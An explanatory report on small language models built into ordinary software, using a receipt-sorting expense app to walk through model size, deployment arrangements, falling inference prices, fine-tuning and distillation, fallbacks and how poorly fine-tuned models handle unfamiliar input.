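# Small language models built into ordinary software, and how to oversee them

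## What does it mean to build a small language model into ordinary software?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, based on patterns in the very large body of writing it was trained on. Most people know these models as chat assistants, but software companies also build them into programs whose main purpose is something else. For example, the to-do app Stuff fills in the date when someone types "Call Sophia Friday", and the document-signing service Signeasy summarises documents. Apple (2025) reported in a press release that both use a language model that comes with its operating systems and runs on the phone itself.

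A *built-in model* is a small language model that runs as a component of ordinary software. The person using the program may never write to the model or know that it exists, and the same can be true of the organisation that bought the program. Falling prices have made built-in models affordable even for minor features, so the question of who oversees them now applies to software that few people would think of as AI.

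### One receipt

An employer might buy its staff an expense-report program with a small language model built in. When an employee photographs a restaurant bill, the program uses the model to file the bill under one of six headings: meals, travel, lodging, client entertainment, office supplies or other.

Text-recognition code first turns the photograph into text. The program then assembles a *prompt*, the text that goes into the model. Much of the prompt is the same every time: an instruction written by a developer at the software company, and the list of permitted categories. The program adds the text from the photograph at the end, say "Trattoria Roma, 2 lasagne, 1 house red, total 47.50". The prompt and the model's answer together make up one *model call*.

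Software splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. Providers also set their prices per token. A call in the expense program takes about 550 tokens, most of them in the prompt. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Running a trained model in this way is called *inference*.

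The computation depends on the model's *parameters*, numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model's predictions fit its training text. The expense program's model has 3 billion of them. Engineers also call parameters *weights*, and a model on a disk is essentially a file of weights. Sandhu, in *Making big leaps with small models*, compares parameters to the settings on a camera. The comparison is fair, except that training sets the parameters and nobody adjusts them individually by hand.

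An unconstrained model might answer "This looks like a business lunch!", which is useless to a program that accepts only one of six labels. Developers therefore fix the format of the answer in advance. In Apple's method (Apple, 2025), the developer declares a data type, in this case a record with one field and six allowed values. Apple's software adds a description of that format to the prompt, and the model usually follows it because Apple has trained it on examples of such descriptions. The software also enforces the format through constrained decoding, which rules out, at each step, every token that would break it. The result is something like `{"category": "meals"}`.

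Google's *Structured output support for the Prompt API* gives an even smaller example, using a model in the Chrome browser. A web page sends the model a post about mugs and glaze, with a prompt asking whether the post is about pottery, and restricts the answer to true or false. The model returns "true". Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of the answer, so it would allow "travel" for the trattoria bill as well as "meals".

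From here on, ordinary code reads the category and applies the employer's rules. For example, it approves a meal under 60 euros and sends a client entertainment expense to a manager. The employee sees a form with "Meals" already filled in. Across all its customers, the program calls the model a million times a day, for a total of 550 million tokens, and nobody could read more than a small fraction of that traffic.

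MoneyCoach, a real personal-finance app, comes close to this. It uses Apple's local model to suggest a category and subcategory for each expense. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The first IOS apps to take advantage of Apple's local AI* described the feature as "nothing revolutionary" but enough to save dozens of taps a day.

### Fitting the model to the device and the task

The number of parameters largely determines how much memory a model needs. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes, more than most phones have available for one feature. *Quantization* means storing the parameters with fewer bits. The same model needs 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and 0.75 gigabytes at 2 bits.

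Apple compressed most of the weights in its own model of about 3 billion parameters to 2 bits each, then trained a small set of additional weights to recover some of the lost quality. By Apple's own measurements, the compressed model did about 4.6% worse on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.5% better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The loss is modest for such a large saving in memory, though neither test is a good guide to how well the model handles receipts.

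*Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task. The expense company could fine-tune its model on old receipts that accountants have sorted. *Distillation* trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The company could instead have a large model sort the receipts and train the small one on the results.

Apple used distillation to train its on-device model, and it gives developers a toolkit for fine-tuning that model with *adapters*, small sets of extra weights used alongside the original ones. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so developers have to retrain it whenever Apple releases a new version.

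### What counts as small

The most useful definition comes from *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA that argues for using small models in much of the work that large ones now do. The paper defines a *small language model* as one that fits on a common consumer device and runs there fast enough to be practical for one user, and a large one as any other language model. According to the paper, most models under 10 billion parameters would qualify as small in 2025.

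The definition deliberately omits a parameter limit, which would soon go out of date as hardware improves. A model that strains a laptop today may run easily on a phone in three years. Defining small models by whether they can run on a device also reflects the reason people train them, which is to run them on a device or on a tight budget.

Other writers define small language models by size, but their numbers differ. In *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, Sharma and Mehta (2025) use a range of 1 to 12 billion parameters, with exceptions up to about 20 billion. Sandhu gives 3 to 14 billion for Apple's and Microsoft's small models, and puts models of 10 to 100 million in a separate "super tiny" class.

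Apple's newest models show how quickly such ranges go out of date. *Apple's third-generation Foundation Models explained* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the company announced a new generation in June 2026, and that one of its two on-device models has 20 billion parameters. Apple explains that the full model sits in flash storage, where a phone keeps its photos and apps. The device activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters for each request, loading the specialised parts of the model into working memory as needed. The model's parameter count is at or above the top of every range above. It is still small, or nearly so, by the device test, but it requires Apple's most capable chips, and the NVIDIA definition leaves open how common a "common" device has to be.

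The definition also depends on where a model *could* run, so the expense program's model is still a small language model even if it only ever runs in a data centre.

### Four arrangements

A single model call involves several parties. The *model producer* trained or fine-tuned the model. The *software vendor* builds the model into a program and supplies it. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the program in its own work, and the *user* is the person at the screen.

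In the expense example the vendor is the expense-software company, the deployer is the employer and the user is the employee with the receipt. That holds for all four arrangements below. What varies is the producer, and who operates the machine on which the model runs. (A consumer app such as MoneyCoach usually has no deployer at all, only a user.)

| Arrangement | Model producer | Where the model runs |
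|---|---|---|
| The program calls an outside provider | Usually the provider, sometimes a third company whose model the provider hosts | The provider's data centre |
| The program calls the vendor's own server | Whoever trained the original model, plus the vendor if it fine-tuned it | Machines that the vendor owns or rents |
| The program uses a model from the operating system or browser | The maker of that system or browser, such as Apple or Google | The user's device |
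| The program ships with its own weights | Whoever trained the original model, plus the vendor if it fine-tuned it | The user's device |

Calling an outside provider requires the least work from the vendor's engineers. The program sends each prompt over the internet, and the vendor pays for the tokens. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* describes this as the typical set-up for today's AI agents. In the expense example, this sends the text of every receipt to another company.

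A vendor can run a model with published weights on its own server, using serving software such as vLLM. The vendor then controls the model and is responsible for the infrastructure. The NVIDIA paper acknowledges that calculations that make this option look cheap often omit the costs of setting up the infrastructure and hiring people to maintain it.

Developers avoid most of that work when the operating system or browser supplies the model. Apple charges developers nothing for inference and, according to PhoneArena, says three lines of code are enough to get started. *Introduction to Foundation Models*, a guide on a developer's own site, notes that a model already on the device does not add to the app's size.

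In return, the vendor reaches fewer users, because some computers can't run the model. Google's *The Prompt API* lists the requirements for Chrome's built-in model as at least 22 gigabytes of free disk space, plus either more than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory or both 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory and four processor cores. The vendor also doesn't control when the model changes. Google notes that the model's size may vary as the browser updates it, so a prompt tested in spring may run on a different model by autumn.

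A vendor that ships its own weights avoids that problem, because the model changes only when the vendor changes it. The weights take up space on the user's disk, about 1.5 gigabytes for the expense program's model at 4 bits per weight. Apple's *Foundation Models* documentation describes one way to ship a model, in which the developer exports an open-source model and runs it on the device through the same programming interface used for Apple's own.

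That shared interface makes it easier to switch between arrangements. Apple's *Foundation Models framework* page now lists server models such as Claude and Gemini, which developers can use through the same interface as the on-device model. The expense company could move its receipt sorter from the phone to a provider's data centre in a routine update, and the box on the form would still read "Meals". How much an outsider could detect depends on the arrangement.

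### Built-in models, chat assistants and agents

Someone who uses a chat assistant writes the prompt and reads the answer. They know that a model produced it, and they can rephrase the question or push back. In the expense program, the vendor's code writes the prompt and reads the answer. A model can be adequate for this without being good at conversation. Apple says its 3-billion-parameter model suits tasks such as summarising and extracting information but was not designed as a chatbot for general knowledge.

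Ordinary software with a built-in model differs from an *agent* in what decides the next step. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* describes two designs. Under "language model agency", the model chooses which tools to use and in what order. Under "code agency", a conventional program controls the sequence and calls the model only for particular language tasks. The paper calls both designs agents, but it is probably clearer to use the word more narrowly, only for systems in which the model chooses its own steps. The receipt sorter is not an agent in this narrower sense, because its model returns one of six labels and cannot open a file or send a message.

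The border is blurry. Apple's framework lets developers supply *tools*, functions in the app that the model can call to get more information. If the expense program let its model decide whether to look up an unfamiliar merchant, the model would be choosing a step, though a small one.

The same model can also do both kinds of work. According to Hindustan Times' *iOS 27.3 gives iPhones agentic AI powers*, Apple's on-device models also process some of the actions of Siri AI, an assistant that can combine several actions across apps but will not shop or pay on its own. "Built-in" therefore describes the job a model does in a particular program, and no one could identify that job by examining only the model's weights.

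### The oversight question

People can supervise a model only if they know it is there. An employer that thinks its receipt sorter follows a list of fixed rules has no reason to measure how often it errs, and an employee whose lunch was filed under client entertainment will probably blame a colleague or a typing mistake. Sandhu suggests AI registries, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and colleagues have advocated, as one way to manage the risks of small models, but a registry would not by itself tell an employer which of its programs contain a model. Someone using a chat assistant knows from the first message that a model is there. When the model is built into other software, the vendor knows, but the producer may not, since a company that publishes weights for anyone to download need never learn where they end up. The deployer and the user know only if the vendor tells them or they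 find out for themselves.

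## Why is a model call now cheap enough to put in any feature?

A call to a small model needs little arithmetic or memory, and providers have cut their prices steeply since 2022. A vendor can now sort a million receipts with a hosted model for less than it would probably pay one person for an afternoon's work.

### What one call takes to compute

To process one token, a computer uses nearly every parameter in the model once, in one multiplication and one addition. Engineers therefore estimate the work with a simple rule:

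operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The rule gives 2 × 3 billion × 550, or 3.3 trillion, operations per receipt for the expense program's model, and 77 trillion for a model with 70 billion parameters. It leaves out the work of relating the tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text but is minor in a prompt this short.

Memory depends on size in the same way:

bytes of memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

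At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 gigabytes of memory. One with 70 billion takes up 35 gigabytes, more than any phone and most laptops can spare. Memory also limits speed, because the chip has to read the weights again for each new token of the answer, whereas it can process all the tokens of the prompt in one read. This difference is one reason providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

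Cost therefore rises roughly in proportion to model size. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion, counting delay, energy and operations. This roughly matches the difference in size, since the larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters. By the same logic, a user who cuts inference costs tenfold can run a model ten times larger on the same budget (*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, 2025).

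A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many specialised parts but uses only a few of them for each token. The number of operations therefore depends on the active parameters, while the memory still has to hold every parameter. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model likewise does the arithmetic of a small model but needs the storage of a much larger one. The design seems to help less among the least capable models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared open-weight models and found that ordinary ones, which use every parameter, were still the most cost-efficient at the lowest levels of accuracy.

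A cheap model call is useful only if the model is capable enough, and small models have improved quickly. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed the same mark with 3.8 billion, according to Stanford HAI (2025), Stanford University's AI institute. By the rule above, Phi-3-mini needs about 1/142 as many operations per token for a similar score. Some of this gain may not carry over to other tasks, because developers sometimes train models on benchmark questions, accidentally or deliberately.

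### The receipt sorter's bill

Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) gives the best-known price comparison. In November 2022, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 64.8% on the MMLU benchmark and cost $20 per million tokens. By October 2024, developers could match that score with Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B for $0.07 per million tokens. The report describes this as a more than 280-fold reduction in "approximately 18 months", but the dates it gives are 23 months apart.

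The research institute Epoch AI publishes a dataset with the same two prices and the steps between them. The largest step was the first, in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2, a tenfold cut in about three months. The price fell another 29-fold over the next 19 months. The dataset also includes Meta's Llama-3.2-Instruct-3B, which is the same size as the model in the expense program. It cost $0.08 in September 2024 and scored 64.0% on MMLU, just under GPT-3.5.

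At one million calls a day and 550 tokens a call, the expense company would pay the following:

| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Receipts per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (November 2022) | $11,000 | 91 |
| $2 (March 2023) | $1,100 | 909 |
| $0.07 (October 2024) | $38.50 | about 26,000 |

The feature would cost about $4 million a year at the first price and about $14,000 a year at the last. At $4 million, someone would have to justify the expense of filling in one box on a form.

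These blended prices assume three input tokens for every output token, but a call to the receipt sorter has perhaps 540 input tokens and 10 output tokens. If a provider charges $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, the input costs $27 a day and the output $4, for a total of $31.

A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If the vendor switches to one that writes 500 extra tokens per receipt, the bill at the same prices rises to $231 a day, more than seven times as much, and the employee still sees only the word "Meals". A low price per token guarantees a low price per call only when the model's output is short.

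### How fast prices are falling

Epoch AI measured the trend in model prices by picking a score on a benchmark, finding the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and fitting a line to the logarithm of those prices. Across six benchmarks and many score levels, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The fastest falls began after January 2024, and Epoch cautions that they may not last. It excluded reasoning models because their price per token is a poor guide to what they cost to use.

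Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged for them, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models with the best score at their price, the cost of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. After separating out the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they estimated that better algorithms cut the cost by a factor of about three each year.

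Their averages combine very different rates for strong and weak models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of the highest-scoring group fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest-scoring group fell only 1.7-fold. A receipt sorter doesn't need graduate-level science, so the slower rate is probably the better guide for this kind of feature. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found a similar rate in a different dataset, with prices of economy-tier models halving every 1.10 years, or falling 1.9-fold a year.

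*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the most cautious estimate, based on 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu used a method that statisticians apply to computer prices, estimating how price depends on quality and then how the price of constant quality changes each month. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of the estimated decline took place in 2025.

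Even the 40% estimate depends on the quality scale. Six of the ten benchmarks used to set that scale showed signs that some models might have trained on the questions. Without those six, the estimate drops to about 29% a year and its interval includes zero.

Some of the gap between these studies comes from what they track. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest models at a given level, whereas Zhu's main index covers the whole market. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025, and it fell by only about 37% a year. The choice of period may explain some of the remaining gap, since these two estimates from Zhu begin in January 2025, after the steep cuts of 2023 and 2024. It can't explain all of it, because a version of Zhu's index that goes back to February 2024 fell even more slowly, by a little over 20% a year, with an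 interval that includes zero.

Zhu also found that the prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Prices for a given quality fell faster because companies released better models at similar prices. Two of the three largest monthly drops came mostly from OpenAI's cheaper *mini* and *nano* models. To get most of the savings, a vendor therefore has to keep replacing its built-in model, and each replacement can change how the program sorts receipts.

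The price of a finished task is harder to estimate than the price of a token, because a new model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. Zhu's three estimates of the per-task trend differ even on whether the price rose or fell, and all three intervals include zero. Zhu withdrew a per-task result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. The data contain only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, taken in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply it to all earlier months.

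A 2026 report by Emberson and Roodman at Epoch AI, which Zhu discusses, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, too few to confirm or refute it.

The dispute matters less for the receipt sorter, because its answer is one of six labels. Its cost per task follows the price per token as long as the vendor avoids reasoning models. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose by 3 to 18 times a year, because those models are larger and generate far more text before answering. Model calls are cheap enough for any feature that needs only short, easy jobs, and many features do.

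The current price also matters more to the vendor than how fast it is falling. At $38.50 a day, halving the price again would save less than $20 a day, and the feature would still be cheap if prices stopped falling.

Prices could rise again if providers are selling below cost to win customers. Epoch AI considered the milder possibility that shrinking profit margins explain some of the price falls, and found no clear evidence for it. A rough calculation suggests that small models don't need a subsidy. Processing a million receipts takes 3.3 million trillion operations. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for current data-centre hardware, would finish in about 2.3 hours. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the computing costs less than $5. A provider also has to pay for staff, networks and idle time, but the $38.50 price leaves room for those expenses.

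### Moving the cost to the user's device

When the model runs on the employee's phone, the vendor pays nothing for each call because the employee supplies the electricity, storage and chip.

Sorting a receipt on a phone uses little electricity. If it makes the phone draw an extra 5 watts for three seconds, it uses 15 joules, or about 0.03% of a typical 15-watt-hour battery. At the same rate, a feature that calls the model a thousand times a day, for instance to check every sentence as someone types, would use more than a quarter of the battery. That energy would come from the user's battery, so the vendor has less reason to limit the number of calls.

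Storage and memory are the larger burden. One copy of the weights on a server can serve every customer, but on-device inference requires a copy on each device. If ten apps on a phone each shipped their own 1.5-gigabyte model, the models would take up 15 gigabytes. Apps can avoid this duplication by sharing a model that comes with the operating system.

The model also needs working memory while it runs, and a phone with too little can't run it. A shortage of memory chips, such as the one in 2026, should therefore slow the spread of on-device models, because it gives manufacturers more reason to economise on memory and users more reason to keep old phones that can't run the model. Memory costs data centres more too, but they divide the cost of each gigabyte among many users.

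With on-device inference, the vendor also gets no invoices for model use. If it called an outside provider, its accounts would show that it uses a model, and how much. When the same feature runs on customers' phones, its finance department would find no record of it.

### Whether busy servers stay cheaper

The main economic argument for central servers is that they can be kept busy. Once a chip has read a model's weights from memory, it can use them for many people's requests at the same time, so the cost of reading them is shared. A phone usually has only one person's request to process, and its chip is idle most of the day.

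*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* acknowledges that a server running a small specialist model is harder to keep fully loaded than one running a large general model that everyone uses, so idle time could cancel out the savings from a smaller model. The researchers call this a valid view, describe the economics as "highly case-specific" and concede that "the jury is still out". They still expect small models to prevail, because software for sharing work among servers is improving and the cost of setting up the infrastructure is falling.

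Idle time can cancel the advantage. The expense company's million receipts keep one chip busy for about 2.3 hours a day. If the company rents that chip around the clock at $2 an hour, it pays $48 a day, more than the $38.50 a provider would charge at the 2024 price. It might also need a second chip at the end of the month, when everyone files their expenses. A provider that hosts the same small model for thousands of customers can use the idle hours for other customers' work.

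The objection is much weaker against small models in general than against a vendor running its own lightly used server, because a provider can keep a popular small model as busy as a large one. A model that the vendor has fine-tuned for itself is harder to keep busy, because no other customer will use it.

The researchers' two reasons for optimism also concern servers, and they do little to settle whether running a model on a phone is cheaper than running it in a data centre. The answer depends on whose costs you count. The phone is probably less efficient when you include all the memory and hardware involved. But the vendor has no reason to include them, because the user has already bought the phone. The vendor would have to pay a provider to run the model in a data centre, but pays nothing when it runs on the user's phone.

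At a million calls a day, the difference is about $14,000 a year, much less than the salary of an engineer who could make the feature work on every customer's phone. A vendor of that size will probably choose on other grounds, such as keeping receipts private or letting the program work offline. At a billion calls a day, the provider's bill would be $14 million a year. A company that makes a browser or an operating system for hundreds of millions of people could easily reach that volume with one popular feature, so it has far more to gain from using its customers' hardware.

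## How does a developer replace a large model with a small fine-tuned one?

Software companies often build a feature on a large general model first, because such a model can work from written instructions alone. Suppose the expense company launched its receipt sorter on a 70-billion-parameter model and now wants a 3-billion-parameter one to do the same job.

Replacing a large model with a small one and keeping the same prompt may not work. In ITPro's *Are small language models finally having their moment?*, a product manager at the software company Qt Group estimated that a *frontier model*, one of the most capable available, gives a good code suggestion about 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for an untuned smaller model. He added that his company had fine-tuned small models until they matched bigger ones. These are one company's round figures, and one of its "smaller" models had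 70 billion parameters.

The NVIDIA paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* describes six steps for replacing a large model with a small one: log the calls, clean the data, cluster the tasks, choose a model, fine-tune it and repeat. The steps are meant for agents, but they suit a receipt sorter at least as well, because the sorter makes one narrow kind of call again and again.

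### Six steps for one receipt sorter

The company starts by recording each prompt it sends to the large model and each answer it gets back. The researchers advise encrypting these logs, restricting who can read them and removing any trace of where each record came from. As a rule of thumb, they consider 10,000 to 100,000 examples enough to fine-tune a small model. At a million calls a day, the company would have 100,000 in under two and a half hours, but it should still spread the sample over several weeks, because one afternoon's receipts might include very few from hotels.

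Narrow tasks may need fewer examples. Huang, Drietomský and colleagues at Mastercard used 6,125 to train models that extract merchant details from card transactions (*How Small Can You Go?*, 2026). *Low-Resource Fine-Tuning for Multi-Task Structured Information Extraction* (2025) reports good results from 100 to 1,000 examples per task. Rare categories require more examples. If 1% of receipts are for office supplies, 10,000 examples contain only about 100 of them.

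Cleaning means removing personal data, which could otherwise leak from one customer's account to another through the trained model. Automated tools can mask names and card numbers, but a tool that masks every name would also remove "Trattoria Roma", the best clue to the right category. Cleaning also means looking for wrong answers, since the large model's logged answers may be incorrect. Employees and accountants fix some of these mistakes, and their corrections are better training data than the original answers.

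Next, a clustering algorithm groups similar prompts to find recurring jobs. The expense company already knows about receipt sorting, but it might find in its logs that the program also uses the large model to explain travel rules to employees. The company could move the sorting to a small model and keep the large model for the explanations.

Developers choose the small model by comparing candidates' scores on similar tasks, their licences and the memory they need. The company then fine-tunes the chosen model on thousands of receipts labelled with their correct categories, and repeats the process as new kinds of receipts arrive.

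### Training a small correction

Full fine-tuning changes all 3 billion weights, and the training software has to hold several extra numbers in memory for each one. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them:

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, a grid of numbers. If it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a correction with the same dimensions as W, but training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, 0.4% of the number in W.

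The 8 in this example is the *rank*. It limits how complicated the correction can be, which does little harm if the new task requires only a simple change to what the model already does. After training, the developer can either add BA to W once and run the result at the original speed, or keep BA as a separate adapter so that several adapters can share one copy of the base model.

Huang and colleagues compared ranks 8 and 32 on a model with 3.35 billion parameters. They measured accuracy with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. Rank 8 scored 95.22% and rank 32 scored 95.29%, but the two runs also differed in how fast the weights changed during training.

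Rank mattered much more in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), which trained models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Matching a 70-billion-parameter model took a model with 8 billion parameters at rank 4, but one with only 0.6 billion at rank 32. The training data contained 10.7 million choices, which probably gave the adapters more to learn than Mastercard's few thousand examples.

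The training itself is cheap. Huang and colleagues ran 23 training jobs on a desktop workstation, at an average of about 20 hours each.

### Letting the large model write the answers

Labelling examples by hand can cost more than the large-model calls that the small model replaces. At Walmart, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues sorted survey responses into 16 topics (*Best of Both Worlds*, 2026). They estimated that human labels for training a small model cost $11,000, whereas GPT-3.5 could sort 10,000 responses for $16. At those prices, which date from about 2023, the labels would pay for themselves only after roughly 7 million responses. The expense company processes that many receipts in a week, but a minor feature in a niche program might never handle that many inputs.

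Distillation avoids this expense by training the small model on a large model's answers. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues describe doing this at the legal software company Onit in *A Few Good Clauses* (2026). They used a frontier model to extract details such as payment terms from public contracts, then had a panel of other models score the answers and filter out bad ones. Software also checked that the quoted passages appeared in the contracts. The process produced 89,517 training labels.

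The developer can also train the small model on the probabilities that the large model assigns to possible answers, if the provider reveals them. For a receipt, probabilities of 60% for "meals" and 40% for "client entertainment" give the small model more information than the label "meals" alone.

Either way, the small model can learn the large one's mistakes. If the large model files every hotel restaurant bill under lodging, its replacement will too. A test that uses the large model's answers as the standard will count those errors as correct.

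### Keeping to the format and falling back

Fine-tuning also teaches a model the format the program expects. Before tuning, one 4-billion-parameter model in the Mastercard study always produced readable records, but only 4% of them contained exactly the ten required fields. After tuning, every combination of model and prompt followed the format at least 95.6% of the time. At a million calls a day, even a 1% failure rate means 10,000 broken answers, so constrained decoding remains useful.

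Constrained decoding does less to make the answers correct than putting worked examples in the prompt. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on six models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using Italian medical texts. Constrained decoding raised the models' average score by 3.8 points without slowing them noticeably. Four worked examples raised it by 9.4 points, but the models took 53% longer to run. Using both methods raised it by 13.2 points.

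The program can also send hard cases to a large model. Sharma and Mehta describe a design in which a small model answers first and software checks the answer's format and the model's uncertainty. If the answer fails, another small model tries to repair it, and the program calls the large model only if the repair fails too. For a receipt, the software can measure uncertainty from the probabilities the small model assigns to the six labels. It might accept "meals" at 97% but pass the receipt on if "meals" is at 45% and "client entertainment" is at 40%.

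By the earlier arithmetic, the small model needs 3.3 trillion operations per receipt and the large one needs 77 trillion. If 5% of receipts go on to the large model, the average is 3.3 + 0.05 × 77, or about 7.2 trillion operations per receipt. This is 9% of the computation needed if the large model processed every receipt.

Mathur and colleagues tested a simple version with a small model based on RoBERTa, an older language model that classifies text instead of writing it. The small model scored 96% by itself, against 83% for GPT-3.5. When they sent GPT-3.5 only the responses on which the small model's confidence was below 0.5, the pair scored 97.5%, at 4.4% of the inference cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. A model that is weaker overall can evidently still help with the cases that the small model is least confident about.

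A fallback cannot catch errors that the small model makes with high confidence. It still sends some receipts to an outside provider, about 50,000 a day in this example, which matters if the company switched models to keep receipts private.

### How many calls could move?

The NVIDIA researchers estimated what share of model calls small specialised models could handle in three open-source agents:

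| Agent | What it does | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as engineer and product manager | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows across tools and services | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates ordinary programs by looking at screenshots | 70% |

These figures are best read as informed guesses, because the researchers judged what each agent uses its model for and did not replace any model to check. Their highest estimate is for the agent that reads screenshots, although they say they do not explicitly consider models that process images. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, but it sells chips for running language models of every size, so it isn't obvious whether this would bias the estimates up or down.

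They would keep large models for calls that involve planning, debugging and long conversations. A receipt sorter does none of these, so a vendor could plausibly move all of the sorter's routine calls to a small model.

### Do large models always understand language better?

According to the researchers, the most popular argument against small models is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation on any language task, however narrow. The argument rests partly on *scaling laws*, which are measured patterns of models improving predictably as they grow. It also uses the hypothesis that large models have a "semantic hub", where they combine meanings from different languages and kinds of data. On this view, a large model could connect the Hungarian word "étterem" with restaurants in general, while a small one might lack the capacity to learn such connections.

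The researchers answer that scaling-law studies usually keep the model's design fixed, whereas small models can benefit from designs of their own. These studies also leave out fine-tuning, which can make a small model as reliable as the task requires. It is also practical for a small model to generate more reasoning before it answers. The researchers expect the semantic hub to matter little once software has broken a complex job into simple pieces.

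Fine-tuning is the strongest part of this reply. Extra reasoning can use up the savings that motivated the switch. A developer could also fine-tune the large model, which might then keep its lead. But the researchers claim only that a small model can be good enough, which can be true even if a large one is always slightly better.

The Mastercard results fit both positions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on the same transactions and reported these best scores:

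| Parameters | F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | 96.75% |
| 4 billion | 96.60% |
| 0.8 billion | 94.75% |
| 0.27 billion | 87.35% |

The largest model scored highest, but only 0.15 points above one half its size. The best untuned model scored 75.8%, so training on the task mattered far more than doubling the parameters. These scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the test data to pick the best version of each model. They also didn't test a frontier model.

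Lincoln and colleagues' contract model scored 84.2%, against 82.0% for the best of five frontier models. It also cost 78% to 97% less to run under batched processing. However, the company was testing its own product on just 24 contracts, and it didn't calculate whether the gap of about two points was statistically significant. The model is small only in the number of parameters it activates at once, and the researchers ran it on two data-centre chips, so it may not meet the consumer-device definition of a small model.

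*Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more dramatic result from Amazon Web Services. A model with 350 million parameters, fine-tuned to use software tools, passed 77.55% of the tests in the ToolBench benchmark, compared with 26% for ChatGPT. The result deserves less weight than the gap suggests because the small model had trained on ToolBench's own data and format, the baselines were old, and ChatGPT graded the answers without anyone needing to run the tools. The researchers acknowledge that the model may not work as well outside ToolBench.

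The comparisons with frontier models and ChatGPT tested a small model fine-tuned for the task against large models that were only prompted. Most vendors face roughly this choice, but the results don't show that small models understand language as well as large ones.

### When the input is unfamiliar

The medical study by Ferrazzi and colleagues shows how narrow the advantage can be. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and compared it with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. They tested both models on held-out examples from the training datasets, and then on six datasets that the small model had not been trained on.

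| Model | Familiar datasets | Unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, prompted with examples and constrained decoding | 36.8 | 33.2 |
| 1.7 billion, fine-tuned | 63.9 | 39.3 |
| 32 billion, prompted with examples | 54.7 | 61.7 |

The fine-tuned model led by 9.2 points on familiar data but trailed by 22.4 on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning still helped on unfamiliar data, but it raised the score by only 6.1 points, compared with 27.1 on familiar data.

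Some of this reversal comes from a change in the mix of tasks. Half of the unfamiliar datasets consist of medical exam questions, which depend on broad knowledge, and the large model was already much better at those. The other half involve finding medical terms in a text. If you average only these two kinds of task on the familiar data, the large model leads by about 3 points, so most of the 22-point gap comes from unfamiliar input.

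Oh and Gobet offer a cleaner test of size, because they fine-tuned all their models on the same data. The eight most comparable models had from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On experiments they had trained on, their prediction errors differed by at most 0.028. On 18 new experiments, the errors differed by up to 0.244, almost nine times as much, and the largest model in each family did best. A developer who tests only on examples from the training data could wrongly conclude that size doesn't matter.

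A model's users change even when its task stays the same. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned models on real chat prompts from one period, place or group of users. They then compared each model with another trained on data from the same source as the test prompts. On average, the model with the mismatched data lost 73% of the comparisons, which GPT-4o judged. Chat prompts vary more than receipts, but the expense company would see the same kind of change if it won its first customers in Japan, or if employees began to claim for charging electric cars. The study doesn't show that small models are affected more than large ones, since its models all had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

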